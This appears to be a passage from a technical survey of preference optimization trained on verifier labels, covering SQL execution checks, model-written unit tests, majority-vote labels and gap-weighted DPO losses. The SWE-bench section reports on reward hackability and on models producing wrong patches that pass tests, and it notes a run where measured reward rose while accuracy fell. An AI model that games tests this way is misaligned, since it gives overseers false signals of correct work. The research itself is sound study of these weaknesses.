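Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the execution labels are wrong. To save time on Bird's large databases, they ran many queries in parallel. The processes competed for resources, and some correct queries timed out and were marked incorrect. Because these errors are false negatives, most of the resulting bad pairs would rank one correct query above another. Slow queries would also be more likely to time out, so the labels may partly favor speed. Timeouts probably do not explain the main result, because the reasoning runs used the same databases and still improved.

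Spider, an older and easier benchmark, has the opposite problem. Its databases average about 2,000 rows, against 549,000 for Bird, so a wrong query can return the right records by coincidence. For example, if a question asks how many molecules contain a triple bond, a query that counts triple bonds instead is wrong, but it returns the right number when no molecule in the database has more than one. Spider's development set comes with extra databases that expose many of these coincidences, but its training set does not. The finetuned models also solved at least 99% of Spider's training questions within 16 attempts, which left only 100 to 300 pairs.

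On Spider, DPO with reasoning raised greedy accuracy by 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.1 for Deepseek-coder and 3.3 for CodeS-7B. Under the stricter check with extra databases, the gains were 0.4, 2.0 and 2.2 points. Some of the improvement for Qwen2.5-7B and CodeS-7B may therefore have come from queries that pass only the looser check, although the difference for each model is only about one point, or roughly ten questions.

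### ExCoT and the distance between pairs

In *ExCoT*, Zhai, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of verifier on larger models and chose pairs by how much their queries differ. GPT-4o wrote up to 32 reasoned solutions per question without seeing the reference query. The researchers finetuned Llama-3.1-70B on the correct solutions. They then ran one round of DPO on GPT-4o's solutions, pairing the correct and incorrect queries that had the largest edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other). For two more rounds, they used the model's own solutions and chose the pairs with the smallest distance. Accuracy on Bird rose from 58.14% after finetuning to 66.30% after the first round and 68.51% after the third.

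They compared three ways of choosing pairs, with one round of DPO each:

| Source of the solutions | Random pairs | Most similar | Most different |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.08% | 61.99% | 66.30% |
| The model itself | 66.36% | 67.21% | 66.95% |

The choice mattered for GPT-4o's solutions, where the last two columns differ by about 66 questions. For the model's own solutions, the three results are within 13 questions of each other. Zhai and colleagues suggest that pairs of very different solutions highlight glaring mistakes at first, and that near misses help to correct subtle ones later. Gradient entanglement would also be a reason to prefer dissimilar pairs, but edit distance may be a crude way to find them. *Unintentional Unalignment* reports that, in general settings, edit distance did not predict which pairs lost likelihood, but the similarity of the model's internal representations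 did.

ExCoT also includes a run without reasoning, which only partly supports the Bird result. Accuracy fell from 62.03% after finetuning to 59.97% after DPO. Zhai and colleagues report a gain of 2.6 points because they compare the DPO result with the base model before finetuning. However, the share of queries that execute rose from 94.72% to 96.74%, so DPO can evidently lower accuracy without producing more broken SQL. Zhai and colleagues trained for two epochs per round rather than eight, which may have stopped the drift earlier.

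### What reasoning steps change

Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning makes the implicit reward better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. They tested this on the same pairs of queries, with and without the surrounding reasoning, and the reasoning model ranked them more accurately and consistently than the query-only model. DPO also fixed 32% of the reasoning model's errors in joining tables, compared with 16% of the query-only model's. These results show that reasoning helps but do little to explain why.

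Having reasoning seems to matter more than how good it is. When Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much weaker model, wrote the solutions, DPO raised accuracy from 40.9% to 59.1%. But most of that gain made up for damage from finetuning on poor solutions, and the final score is about the same as the query-only model's 59.0%.

Response length could explain part of the difference. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 2 requires a log-probability gap of 20, which averages 0.45 per token over a 44-token query but only 0.05 over a 404-token response with reasoning. A long response can satisfy the loss with small changes to each token, which might preserve the model's ability to write SQL. A query-only run would need $\beta$ of about 0.9 to have the same per-token change at that margin, but the highest value Liu and colleagues tested was 0.2. The reasoning models were also finetuned on 16 different solutions per question,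 while the query-only models were finetuned on one reference query, so the amount and variety of data changed along with the format.

Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite effect in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on Bird with $\beta=0.3$ and LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights. DPO slightly raised accuracy without reasoning but lowered it with reasoning. The table compares greedy accuracy on Bird in the three studies, using the Qwen2.5-7B results for the first.

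| Study | No reasoning: finetuned | No reasoning: after DPO | Reasoning: finetuned | Reasoning: after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 58.8% | 59.0% | 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Zhai and colleagues | 62.03% | 59.97% | 58.14% | 68.51% |
| Jang and colleagues | 56.91% | 57.64% | 56.88% | 54.02% |

On Spider, which Jang and colleagues used only for testing, greedy accuracy with reasoning fell from 84.59% to 69.14%. Majority-vote accuracy over eight samples fell only from 87.07% to 83.33%, so the model could usually still find the right query. Their best greedy results, 58.23% on Bird and 86.20% on Spider, came from training the model to reason only on harder questions. If both formats produced correct queries for a question in all 16 attempts, Jang and colleagues marked the direct answer as chosen and the reasoned one as rejected. Both responses in such a pair are correct, but the preference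 deliberately teaches the model to be brief.

The three studies differ in model, learning rate, $\beta$, number of pairs and source of the reasoning, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the result. Reasoning steps do not reliably prevent over-optimization in DPO. None of the studies varied response length while holding the rest of training fixed.

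## Programs checked by unit tests

Even a long list of unit tests covers only a few of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all. Many programming tasks come without tests, and developers then have a language model write them. These tests can have the wrong expected output, which makes correct programs fail. PLUM, DSTC and preference optimization with pseudo feedback build preference pairs from model-written tests, and differ mainly in how they limit the effect of bad tests.

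### From test results to pairs

*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) scores a program by the share $r$ of tests it passes. Under the strict rule, the chosen program must have $r=1$ and the rejected program must have $r<1$.

Suppose four programs pass 10, 9, 5 and 0 of ten tests. The strict rule gives three pairs, each preferring the first program. It treats a program that fails on one unusual input the same as one that gets everything wrong, and it does not rank the three programs that fail. If the best program had passed only 9 tests, the task would have produced no pairs. This is most likely to happen on hard tasks.

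A looser rule keeps some of the information in partial passes:

$$r_w \ge \epsilon, \qquad r_w - r_l > \delta$$

With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.3$, the same four programs give five pairs, including one that ranks a program passing 9 tests above one passing 5. Some chosen programs then fail tests, which is a problem unless the tests are wrong, in which case it is an advantage.

### How often tests are wrong

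HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems, comes with a few human-written tests per problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2023 paper by Liu, Xia and colleagues, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, which expanded these tests 80-fold. Model scores fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts allowed. Errors also affected 11% of the benchmark's own reference solutions. (MBPP, a similar benchmark, has leaky tests too.)

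SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must write a patch, a change to existing code, that resolves a real issue in a Python project. The benchmark checks each patch with tests from the developers' own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches from three coding agents. On average, 7.8% failed other tests that the developers had already written but the benchmark does not run. For 29.6%, a model-written test revealed behaviour that differed from the human fix. Different behaviour is not always wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

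In *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote plausible but wrong patches and then tests to catch them. One Django task involves sending a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test uses only a text password, and 25 patches that don't convert the password to text passed it. Those patches are wrong only if a numeric password ever has to work.

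| Study | Passing patches | Found wrong | Who wrote the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | about 11% | Developers and a model, with human review |
| *UTBoost* (2025) | 584 | 15.7% | A model |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 19.8% | A model |

These percentages are shares of the patches that passed, not false-positive rates. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the top agent's pass rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stricter tests. If every patch that failed the original tests was wrong, then 37.8% of the agent's patches were wrong, and the original tests accepted 44% of those, which is the false-positive rate.

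For preference pairs, the share of passing patches that are wrong matters more, because passing patches become the chosen responses. If that share is 11% to 20% and nearly all rejected patches are also wrong, a similar share of pairs would be hidden ties between two wrong patches. Actual training data may be somewhat cleaner. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran 873 passing patches from the data used to finetune an open coding agent, all of which differed in their text from the reference fix. A model reviewed the differences in behavior when the patches were run and judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes.

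An attacker who looks for wrong patches that pass the tests finds many more. For 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch that behaves differently from the reference, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. Human-written tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an audit in which OpenAI found such tests in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from the benchmark.

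Adding tests written by a model can make a test suite reject more correct programs. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block known wrong patches, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the reference patch. Running every new test on a trusted solution catches these failures, but most tasks used for preference training have no trusted solution. This check also misses tests that accept the reference but reject a different correct solution.

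### PLUM: tests from a stronger model

*PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 write both a reference solution and tests for each task, and kept the tests only if the solution passed them. Between 42% and 64% survived, depending on the dataset, leaving three to five tests per task. This filter removes tests that contradict GPT-4's solution, but keeps tests that share the solution's misreading of the task.

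The policy then generated 20 programs per task, or 50 for one harder dataset. Zhang and colleagues discarded the programs that did not run, marked those that passed every test as chosen, and marked the rest as rejected. For DPO, they formed random pairs. For KTO, which needs no pairs, they used every program. The table gives the average score on HumanEval, MBPP and the expanded versions of both, after training on tasks from the OSS-Instruct dataset.

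| Model | Before | Finetuning on passing programs | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen-1.5-Chat | 76.8% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8% | 70.1% | 74.9% | 76.2% |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9% | 70.6% | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 71.8% | 71.7% | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 64.9% | 58.2% | 64.7% | 65.9% |

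DPO improved five of the six models and KTO improved all six. Finetuning on the passing programs alone lowered the scores of four, so the rejected programs evidently provide useful information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO sometimes does worse than KTO because it can lower the reward of the chosen programs, the effect seen on GSM8K. But KTO also trained on more programs, which could explain part of its lead.

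The kind of rejected program matters too. Using only programs that do not run as the rejected ones was worse in most cases and sometimes harmful. In another KTO experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the rejected programs by inserting small errors into correct ones, such as a swapped operator or an off-by-one mistake. All four models they tested ended below their starting scores. CodeQwen fell from 76.8% to 73.9%, but rose to 79.3% when the rejected programs were its own failures. The inserted errors may be unlike the mistakes models make themselves, and they leave the correct and rejected programs with almost identical text.

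### DSTC: running every program against every test

*DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the policy write several responses to each task, each with a program and a test, and runs every program against every test. It uses no model stronger than the policy.

Take the task of returning the largest number in a list. Four responses contain these tests:

- Test a: the list 2, 7, 5, with expected value 5 (an error, since the answer is 7)
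- Test b: the list 1, 4, 2, with expected value 4
- Test c: the list −3, −1, −2, with expected value −1
- Test d: the list 1, 2, 3, with expected value 3

| Program | Test a | Test b | Test c | Test d | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | fail | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| B: never returns less than 0 | fail | pass | fail | pass | 2 |
| C: returns the first number | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |
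| D: returns the last number | pass | fail | fail | pass | 2 |
| Programs that pass | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | |

A naive scheme judges each program by the test in its own response. Programs A and C fail their tests, while B and D pass theirs, so the scheme ranks B and D above both A and C, which gives four pairs. Only A is correct, so the two pairs that rank B and D above it are inverted. The other two pairs rank one wrong program above another, which hides a tie. With the right value in test a, program A would have passed and the inverted pairs would not have formed.

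DSTC makes four selections from the grid:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests, here A.
2. The chosen test is the hardest one that the chosen program passes. This is c, which no other program passes.
3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails, here d.
4. The rejected program is the one with the fewest passes among those that fail the rejected test, here C.

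The resulting pair correctly ranks A above C. The bad test made program A fail one of its four tests, which was not enough to change the outcome. The bad test also could not become the chosen test, because A fails it. For the rejected program, failing a test that most programs pass is fairly strong evidence of an error.

The rule protects less well against a bad test that matches a program's bug. Suppose test a is correct but the expected value in test c is 0. Program B passes all four tests and A passes three, so B is the chosen program, and test c is the chosen test because only B passes it. The rejected program is still C, so the pair is a hidden tie rather than an inversion, but training on these choices teaches the policy to write both the bug and the test that hides it.

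Liu, Zhang and colleagues then append the selected test to each program and train on the combined text. When run, the chosen program passes its test and the rejected program fails its own, so the label is accurate for the combination even if the two programs are equally good. Appending the tests may not protect the programs themselves, however. If a correct program fails a wrong test, the combined text does contain an error, but DPO lowers the probability of both the program and the test.

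To measure the quality of the pairs, they had DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a much larger model, write new tests. They report how often the chosen program passed, how often the rejected one passed, and how often the order was right. The shares of the other kinds of pair follow by subtraction:

| Pairs | Right order | Both correct | Both wrong | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.2% | 18.9% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
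| DSTC | 36.9% | 15.0% | 46.4% | 1.7% |

DSTC has 22 correctly ordered pairs for each inverted one, compared with 6 for the baseline. It reduces hidden ties much less, and they still make up 61% of the pairs. These shares are approximate because the larger model's tests can be wrong too.

The next table gives results for StarCoder2-15B-Instruct. The average covers eight scores on HumanEval, MBPP and the harder BigCodeBench.

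| Training | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 47.5% |
| DPO, baseline pairs | 70.1% | 47.8% |
| DPO, DSTC | 74.4% | 49.2% |
| DPO, DSTC without appended tests | 72.0% | 48.7% |
| DPO, DSTC without the selection rule | 71.3% | 48.0% |
| KTO, baseline data | 62.8% | 45.2% |
| KTO, DSTC | 73.8% | 49.3% |

The selection rule seems to matter more than the appended tests, although the differences are small. DSTC's gain with DPO on HumanEval is four of 164 problems. The clearest effect is on KTO, which lost nine points on HumanEval with the baseline data and gained almost two with DSTC. KTO's advantage in PLUM may therefore depend on reasonably good tests.

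### Pseudo feedback: expected outputs by majority vote

Jiao and colleagues have a language model write only the test inputs, which is easier than working out the expected outputs. They then run several sampled programs on each input and take the most common output as the expected one. The programs come from either GPT-4o or the policy itself.

These tests were checked against reference programs for APPS, a collection of interview and competition problems. Of the expected outputs, 82.4% were right when they came from GPT-4o's programs and 62.7% when they came from programs written by the policy, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model.

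The strict rule would work badly with such tests. If errors were independent, all ten tests for a task would be right 14% of the time with GPT-4o's votes and only 0.9% of the time with the policy's own. On any other task, a program could pass every test only by reproducing every wrong output. Errors probably cluster on hard tasks, so more tasks would have fully correct tests than these figures suggest. Jiao and colleagues adopted the looser rule with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to allow for wrong tests. Under that rule, a correct program that passes only the six valid tests out of ten can still rank above a wrong one that passes two.

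Training also used pairs of unfinished programs, which were scored by having the policy complete each program several times. The table compares sources of tests after one round of DPO.

| Source of the tests | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (finetuned starting model) | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| The dataset | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| Majority vote of the policy's programs | 17.4% | 23.4% |
| The same, with fewer tests | 14.8% | 21.1% |
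| Majority vote of GPT-4o's programs | 17.9% | 24.0% |

The synthetic tests worked at least as well as the dataset's own, even though more than a third of their expected outputs were wrong. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to quantity, since each task had about ten synthetic tests and only five original ones. When they cut the synthetic tests to no more than the original number, the model performed worse than it had at the start. More tests catch more wrong programs and make each program's score depend less on any single bad test.

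After two more rounds with additional tasks, the run that began with GPT-4o's votes and the run that began with the policy's own votes both reached 19.1% on APPS. Scores on the smaller benchmarks were unstable. On HumanEval, the self-labeled run scored 73.2%, 79.3% and 73.8% in successive rounds. This is a reason to be cautious about gains of a few points in any of these experiments.

The method also worked on mathematics, where the majority answer replaces the answer key. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.8% on MATH after finetuning. Training with GPT-4o's answers as labels raised the score to 55.0%, and five rounds with the model's own majority answers then raised it to 57.8%.

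### When the samples share a mistake

A majority vote corrects errors that the programs make independently, but it fails if they tend to make the same one. Suppose the policy writes 20 programs for the largest-number task, and 12 of them wrongly initialize the maximum to zero. On any list of negative numbers, those 12 output 0, which becomes the expected answer, so the eight correct programs fail that test.

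If two of the ten inputs contain only negative numbers, the correct programs pass 8 tests and the wrong ones pass all 10. Under the strict rule, all 96 possible pairs are inverted. Under the looser rule with $\delta=0.3$, the task yields no pairs because the 0.2 gap in pass rate is too small. But if six of the inputs contain only negative numbers, the gap is 0.6 and the looser rule produces the same inverted pairs.

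Training on these pairs makes the shared mistake more common, so more programs are likely to agree on it in the next vote. This effect did not dominate in the experiments on APPS, where the share of valid tests rose from 62.7% to 66.8% in the second self-labeled round and then stayed there. Jiao and colleagues also found that majority outputs were more reliable when more of the programs agreed, so dropping close votes would remove some bad labels, but not those caused by a mistake that nearly every sampled program makes.

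Results from reinforcement learning suggest that longer training can be risky. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with majority-vote rewards in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising. They also cite an experiment in which, at the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were. The rewards were more accurate because when the majority answer is wrong, most other answers are wrong too and correctly get no reward.

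Preference pairs would benefit less from this effect. If the majority answer is wrong, every chosen response is wrong, however accurate the rejections are. Most pairs from that prompt would be hidden ties, and any correct rejected response would create an inversion.

### Training on the edits

PLUM, DSTC and pseudo feedback compare programs that the policy wrote separately. *IterPref* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) instead takes both programs from one debugging session. GPT-4o writes a task, a program and tests, then uses the error messages to revise the program until it passes, with a limit of five revisions. In total, 36.7% of programs passed at the first attempt and 67.5% passed within five revisions. The final version becomes the chosen program, and a random earlier version becomes the rejected one. The resulting dataset, CodeFlow, has 59,302 pairs after filtering out changes that affect only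 comments, names or formatting.

The two programs in a pair often differ in a line or two. In one example, the failing version computes a sample variance by dividing by the length of a list, and the corrected version divides by the length minus one. A test result applies to the whole program, but the edit shows which part caused the failure.

IterPref changes DPO to use this information. A comparison of the two texts finds the lines of the rejected program that the revision altered. If $D$ is the set of tokens on those lines, the implicit reward of the rejected program becomes

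$$\hat r_\theta(y_l) = \beta \sum_{i \in D} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}$$

where $y_{l,<i}$ is the text before token $i$. The chosen program still counts in full. The loss therefore no longer pushes down the lines that the two programs share, which is where gradient entanglement would do the most damage. The table gives averages over nine scores on coding benchmarks.

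| Training on CodeFlow pairs | DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 49.3% |
| DPO | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| DPO with NLL | 43.6% | 46.0% |
| IterPref | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| IterPref with NLL | 49.9% | 52.3% |

Ordinary DPO gained nothing on one model and lost 2.3 points on the other, and adding the likelihood term made both results worse. PLUM's artificially broken programs, which were also close copies of the chosen ones, caused similar harm. The exact boundary of the edit also seems to matter. When Wu, Li and colleagues included one or two extra lines around each edit, CodeQwen's average on HumanEval, MBPP and their expanded versions fell from 82.2% to 76.4%, below its starting score of 77.7%.

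Much of the benefit comes from finetuning on the corrected programs. On the same four benchmarks, finetuning CodeQwen on the chosen programs alone gave an average of 80.8%, so the penalty on the faulty lines added 1.4 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had no earlier instruction training, finetuning raised the average from 63.6% to 80.4%, and IterPref with NLL reached 81.9%. The modified loss probably also acts partly like finetuning, because the shared lines now appear only on the chosen side, so making them more probable widens the margin.

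Wu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the generated tests. A test with a wrong expected value could be especially harmful, because GPT-4o would keep revising a correct program until it returned that value, and the broken version would rank above the original in the training pair. Since the loss penalizes only the changed lines, it would lower the probability of the correct code that GPT-4o had replaced.

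## Score gaps used as weights

If one program passes 9 of 10 unit tests and another for the same task passes 2, both fail under an all-or-nothing label, so they form no pair. If the label depends on the number of tests passed, the first program becomes the chosen response, and the gap of seven tests is extra information about the pair. Plain DPO doesn't use the gap, so it treats this pair like one with scores of 9 and 8. Several losses do use it, but they differ in which pairs they weight more heavily.

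Nearly all the experiments on these losses used scores from learned reward models. None applied the published formulas to unit-test counts, as the examples below do. G3PO, a variant of GRPO, is the only method here that was used to train a policy on a program's verdict.

### Weights, targets and damping

The simplest approach is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight that grows with the gap. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPTune*, use

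$$w = \sigma\big(\beta_2\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and $\beta_2$ sets the sensitivity. For correctly ordered pairs the weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so even the largest gap counts at most twice as much as a near-tie.

A weight can also grow without a ceiling. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, sort responses into levels $g$ and weight each pair by

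$$w = \log\big(1 + e^{\alpha\,|g_w - g_l|}\big)$$

They call the resulting loss multi-level DPO (M-DPO).

A target margin works inside the logistic function instead. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write two earlier methods, ODPO and SimPO, as one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)$$

ODPO uses DPO's implicit reward as $r$, while SimPO uses the length-averaged log-probability. The target $\gamma$ can be the same for every pair or grow with the score gap. The loss keeps falling after the margin passes $\gamma$, whereas IPO's loss is lowest when the margin equals its target. Adding $\gamma$ changes a pair's gradient weight from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(\gamma-m)$.

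Margin-adaptive DPO (MADPO) does the opposite of the first two schemes, giving small gaps more weight and large ones less. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the gap $h$ from a reward model and sets

$$w = \frac{\sigma\big(c(|h|)\,h\big)}{\sigma(h)}, \qquad c(|h|) = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(|h|-\tau)}}$$

The coefficient $c$ is close to $c_{\max}$ for small gaps, equals 1 at the threshold $\tau$, and falls towards $c_{\min}$ for large gaps. If the label contradicts the reward model by $\tau$ or more, the weight is 1.

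The table gives the resulting gradient weights, counting each test as one unit and setting $\beta_2$, $\alpha$ and the target per test to 1. The MADPO weights use $c_{\max}=4$ and $\tau=7$, which Rho used in one experiment, and illustrative values of $c_{\min}=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. The first three columns of numbers are for the start of training, when the margin is zero.

| Scheme | 9 v 8 | 9 v 2 | 10 v 0 | 9 v 2, at $m=3$ |
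|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all-or-nothing label | no pair | no pair | 0.50 | no pair |
| DPO, label from test count | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| OPTune | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| M-DPO | 0.66 | 3.50 | 5.00 | 0.33 |
| Target margin | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MADPO | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

OPTune and the target margin start with the same ratio of weights between pairs, but the ratios diverge during training. With a target of 7, the pair scored 9 and 2 keeps almost its full weight at a margin of 3. Reaching a margin of 7 at $\beta=0.1$ requires a log-probability gap of 70, so a target this large would probably worsen the drop in likelihood seen on GSM8K.

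The weights also depend on the unit of the score. If the scores are shares (0.9 and 0.2) and $\beta_2$ stays at 1, OPTune gives the 9 v 2 pair only 1.27 times the weight of the 9 v 8 pair.

### Results with learned scores

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds on 48,000 prompts, with two new responses per prompt and a learned reward model. GPT-4 judged the outputs. The weighted loss reached a given win score faster than plain DPO.

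To save computation, OPTune also generates new responses only for the prompts with the lowest rewards. Regenerating responses for 70% of the prompts gave a win rate of 16.45% on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, compared with 15.43% for regenerating all of them. OPTune justifies this selection by showing that the lower-scoring half of the prompts produced 68.6% of the next round's gain in reward. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, since an unluckily bad response is likely to be followed by a better one.

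*GFRIEND* trains a judge, a model that compares two answers and explains its choice. *GFRIEND* accepts judgments that agree with the dataset's preference label and rejects the rest. It then splits both groups by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its own text, which gives levels of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The judge reached 83.9% accuracy with M-DPO, which weights pairs using these levels, and 66.2% with plain DPO. The 17.7-point gain is surprising because, with these levels, the heaviest pair counts less than twice as much as the lightest for any $\alpha$. The ablation does not explain the gain.

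Sun and colleagues' method, $\gamma$-PO, gives each pair its own target margin, which is larger when the policy already separates the two responses widely. A penalty keeps the targets from becoming too unequal. Added to SimPO, it raised Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%, though the ordinary win rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. A learned reward model had labelled the pairs. With verifier labels, tying the target to the policy's margin could reinforce a labelling error. If a checker always scores one notation higher, the policy's margin grows on pairs of equally correct answers that differ only in notation, and $\gamma$-PO would then raise their targets.

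Rho tested MADPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with human comparisons as labels and a reward model trained on the same comparisons. A language model judged the summaries. MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 31 to 35 points against plain DPO. It was 2 to 11 points, depending on the sampling temperature, against $\beta$-DPO, which adapts $\beta$ to each batch.

The ablation compared each version with the untrained model:

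| Training | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 42.0 to 44.9 |
| Damping large gaps only | 48.3 to 52.4 |
| Amplifying small gaps only | 80.0 to 83.0 |

Most of the gain therefore came from the small-gap pairs. Damping helped mainly under greedy decoding, where the full method beat the amplification-only version by 5.2 points.

This probably would not carry over to a program's labels. Rho proves that MADPO leads to a policy margin of $c$ times $h$, but the proof assumes that both orders of a pair occur at the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts. At $h=1$ and $c=4$, a label that agrees with the reward model gets a weight of 1.34, and one that contradicts it gets 0.07. So the method amplifies a small preference largely by giving contrary labels almost no weight. If the same deterministic tests supply both the label and the gap, there are no contrary labels, so MADPO would change how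 fast the margin grows but would not give it a finite limit.

### Outliers within a set

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, compare whole sets of responses. Their weighted loss, W-MPO, puts responses that score above the prompt's average in the chosen set $Y^+$ and the others in the rejected set. It then adds a bonus for each response's distance $d$ from the average score:

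$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{W-MPO}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{y\in Y^+} e^{\hat r_\theta(y)+\alpha d(y)}}{\sum_{y\in Y} e^{\hat r_\theta(y)+\alpha d(y)}}, \qquad d(y)=|s(y)-\bar s|$$

Here $Y$ contains all the responses and $\bar s$ is their average score.

The bonus has no effect on the 9 v 2 pair alone. Both programs are 3.5 tests from the average, so their bonuses cancel and the loss is plain DPO. The bonus does have an effect if we add two programs that pass 6 and 3 tests. The average is then 5, and the chosen set contains the programs that pass 9 and 6. If scores are shares of tests passed and $\alpha=5$, the best program gets an upward push of 0.36 at the start of training and the second-best gets 0.08. Without the bonus, both would get 0.25.

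Gupta and colleagues say the bonus increases the influence of outliers, which is true within each set. But a bonus on the chosen side also makes the loss behave as if the policy already preferred that set. If one program out of eight passes a binary check, the upward push on it falls from 0.88 without the bonus to 0.14 at $\alpha=5$. This reduction would protect against a lone false pass but weaken training on a rare correct solution by the same amount.

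On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.1% with W-MPO, up from 49.0% with the unweighted set loss. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate rose from 28.2% to 29.5%. The scores used for weighting came from a learned reward model. In a second experiment, which used ratings from the UltraFeedback dataset, the gains were 1.9 and 1.7 points on the base versions of the two models.

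### Whether a large gap is reliable or easy

OPTune, M-DPO and $\gamma$-PO assume that a large gap means the preference is clear and trustworthy, while MADPO assumes it means the pair is easy and the model has little left to learn from it. Both can be true of the same pair, so the better weighting depends on whether wrong labels or training wasted on easy pairs is the bigger problem.

A small gap is more reason to doubt a label when one reward model supplies both, because a slight scoring error could have reversed the label. In Rho's experiment, people chose the better summary and a reward model estimated the gap, so a small gap did not by itself make the human label unreliable.

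Unit tests are like the second case. One test with a wrong expected output can change the gap between two programs by at most two, which happens when the better program wrongly fails it and the worse one wrongly passes. That can reverse a pair scored 9 and 8, but not a pair scored 9 and 2. A large gap gives less protection when the tests share a mistake, for example because the model that wrote them misread the task, since seven of the ten could then be wrong together.

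A large gap can also be uninformative. A program often scores zero because it does not run, and in PLUM, results were usually worse when all the rejected responses were programs of this kind.

### Choosing pairs from many samples

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye et al., 2025) measured how the size of the score gap affects DPO. The usual practice is to sample about five responses, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. When the number of samples increased from 5 to 200, pairing the best with the worst stopped helping and in several cases made the model worse.

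They then tested which parts of the score distribution the two responses should come from. For each prompt, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of 200 scores. They picked the responses nearest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$, along with the highest and the lowest. They trained four models on each of the 21 kinds of pair that these seven points give. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen response was the highest-scoring of the 200.

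| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| $\mu$ | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

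On all four models, performance rises with the gap and then falls. This is evidence against any weight that keeps growing with the gap and against MADPO's emphasis on the smallest gaps, at least when one reward model supplies both the label and the gap. Xiao and colleagues tracked training loss for six kinds of pairs, all with the best response as the chosen one. Best-versus-worst pairs gave the lowest loss, and the researchers suspect that the models overfitted to them.

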